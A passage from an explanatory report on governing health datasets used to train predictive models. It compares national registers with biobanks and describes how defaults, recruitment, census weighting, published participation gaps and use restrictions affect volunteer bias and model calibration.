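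National registers go further than opt-out, since people enter them by living in a country or using its hospitals, so the Danish test of Delphi-2M could include people who would never have joined a biobank. Registers still miss some needs, because someone who never sees a doctor has no recorded diagnoses. But they can reduce volunteer bias without exposing anyone's full history to a model's developer. A register's managers can publish how many people of each age, area and income have a given diagnosis, and a biobank whose donors all gave consent can use those totals to weight its data.

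### What a governing body can do

A data trust, a biobank's board or a government department has several powers that affect who is in the data and how people use it. Researchers have measured the effects of some of these powers much better than those of others.

| Power | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|
| Setting the default | Opt-out raised inclusion from 21% to 96% in one randomised trial |
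| Funding recruitment | All of Us enrolled many Black Americans, but most didn't complete its health survey |
| Securing reference data for weights | Census weights removed about 69% of the bias in UK Biobank's associations when the traits under test were left out of the weights |
| Publishing participation gaps | Outsiders have used published figures to find bias, but no trial has tested whether publishing them reduces it |
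| Restricting uses | No study described here has measured the effect on models' errors |

Reference data may be the easiest of these to get, because the governing body often has them already, as the hospital behind the ATLAS biobank did. For a new project, the body could require staff to record a few facts about everyone they invite and to ask donors at least some questions in the same words as the census.

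Publishing figures on who is missing from the data takes little extra work. An opt-out scheme can count its objectors by age and district, and a biobank can report what share of each group was invited, agreed and finished. A single figure for the whole dataset isn't enough, as the New Zealand register shows. The most useful figures would compare donors with non-donors on the need the model is meant to predict. Very small groups need some protection, since a table showing that two people in a village objected could identify them.

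Existing restrictions on use mostly concern purpose. A data altruism organisation may not use health data for a goal that the donor didn't allow, but it doesn't have to consider whether the data are good enough for the goals the donor did allow. A board could require that check. For example, it could let researchers use biobank data to study how diseases follow one another, but require a calibration test on ordinary patients before anyone used the resulting model to plan services. The board would need staff able to judge such tests, and it could enforce the rule only while it controlled access to the data. Once a dataset is free to download, as WildChat is, its creators can publish a warning about who is missing from it but can't stop a developer from ignoring the warning.
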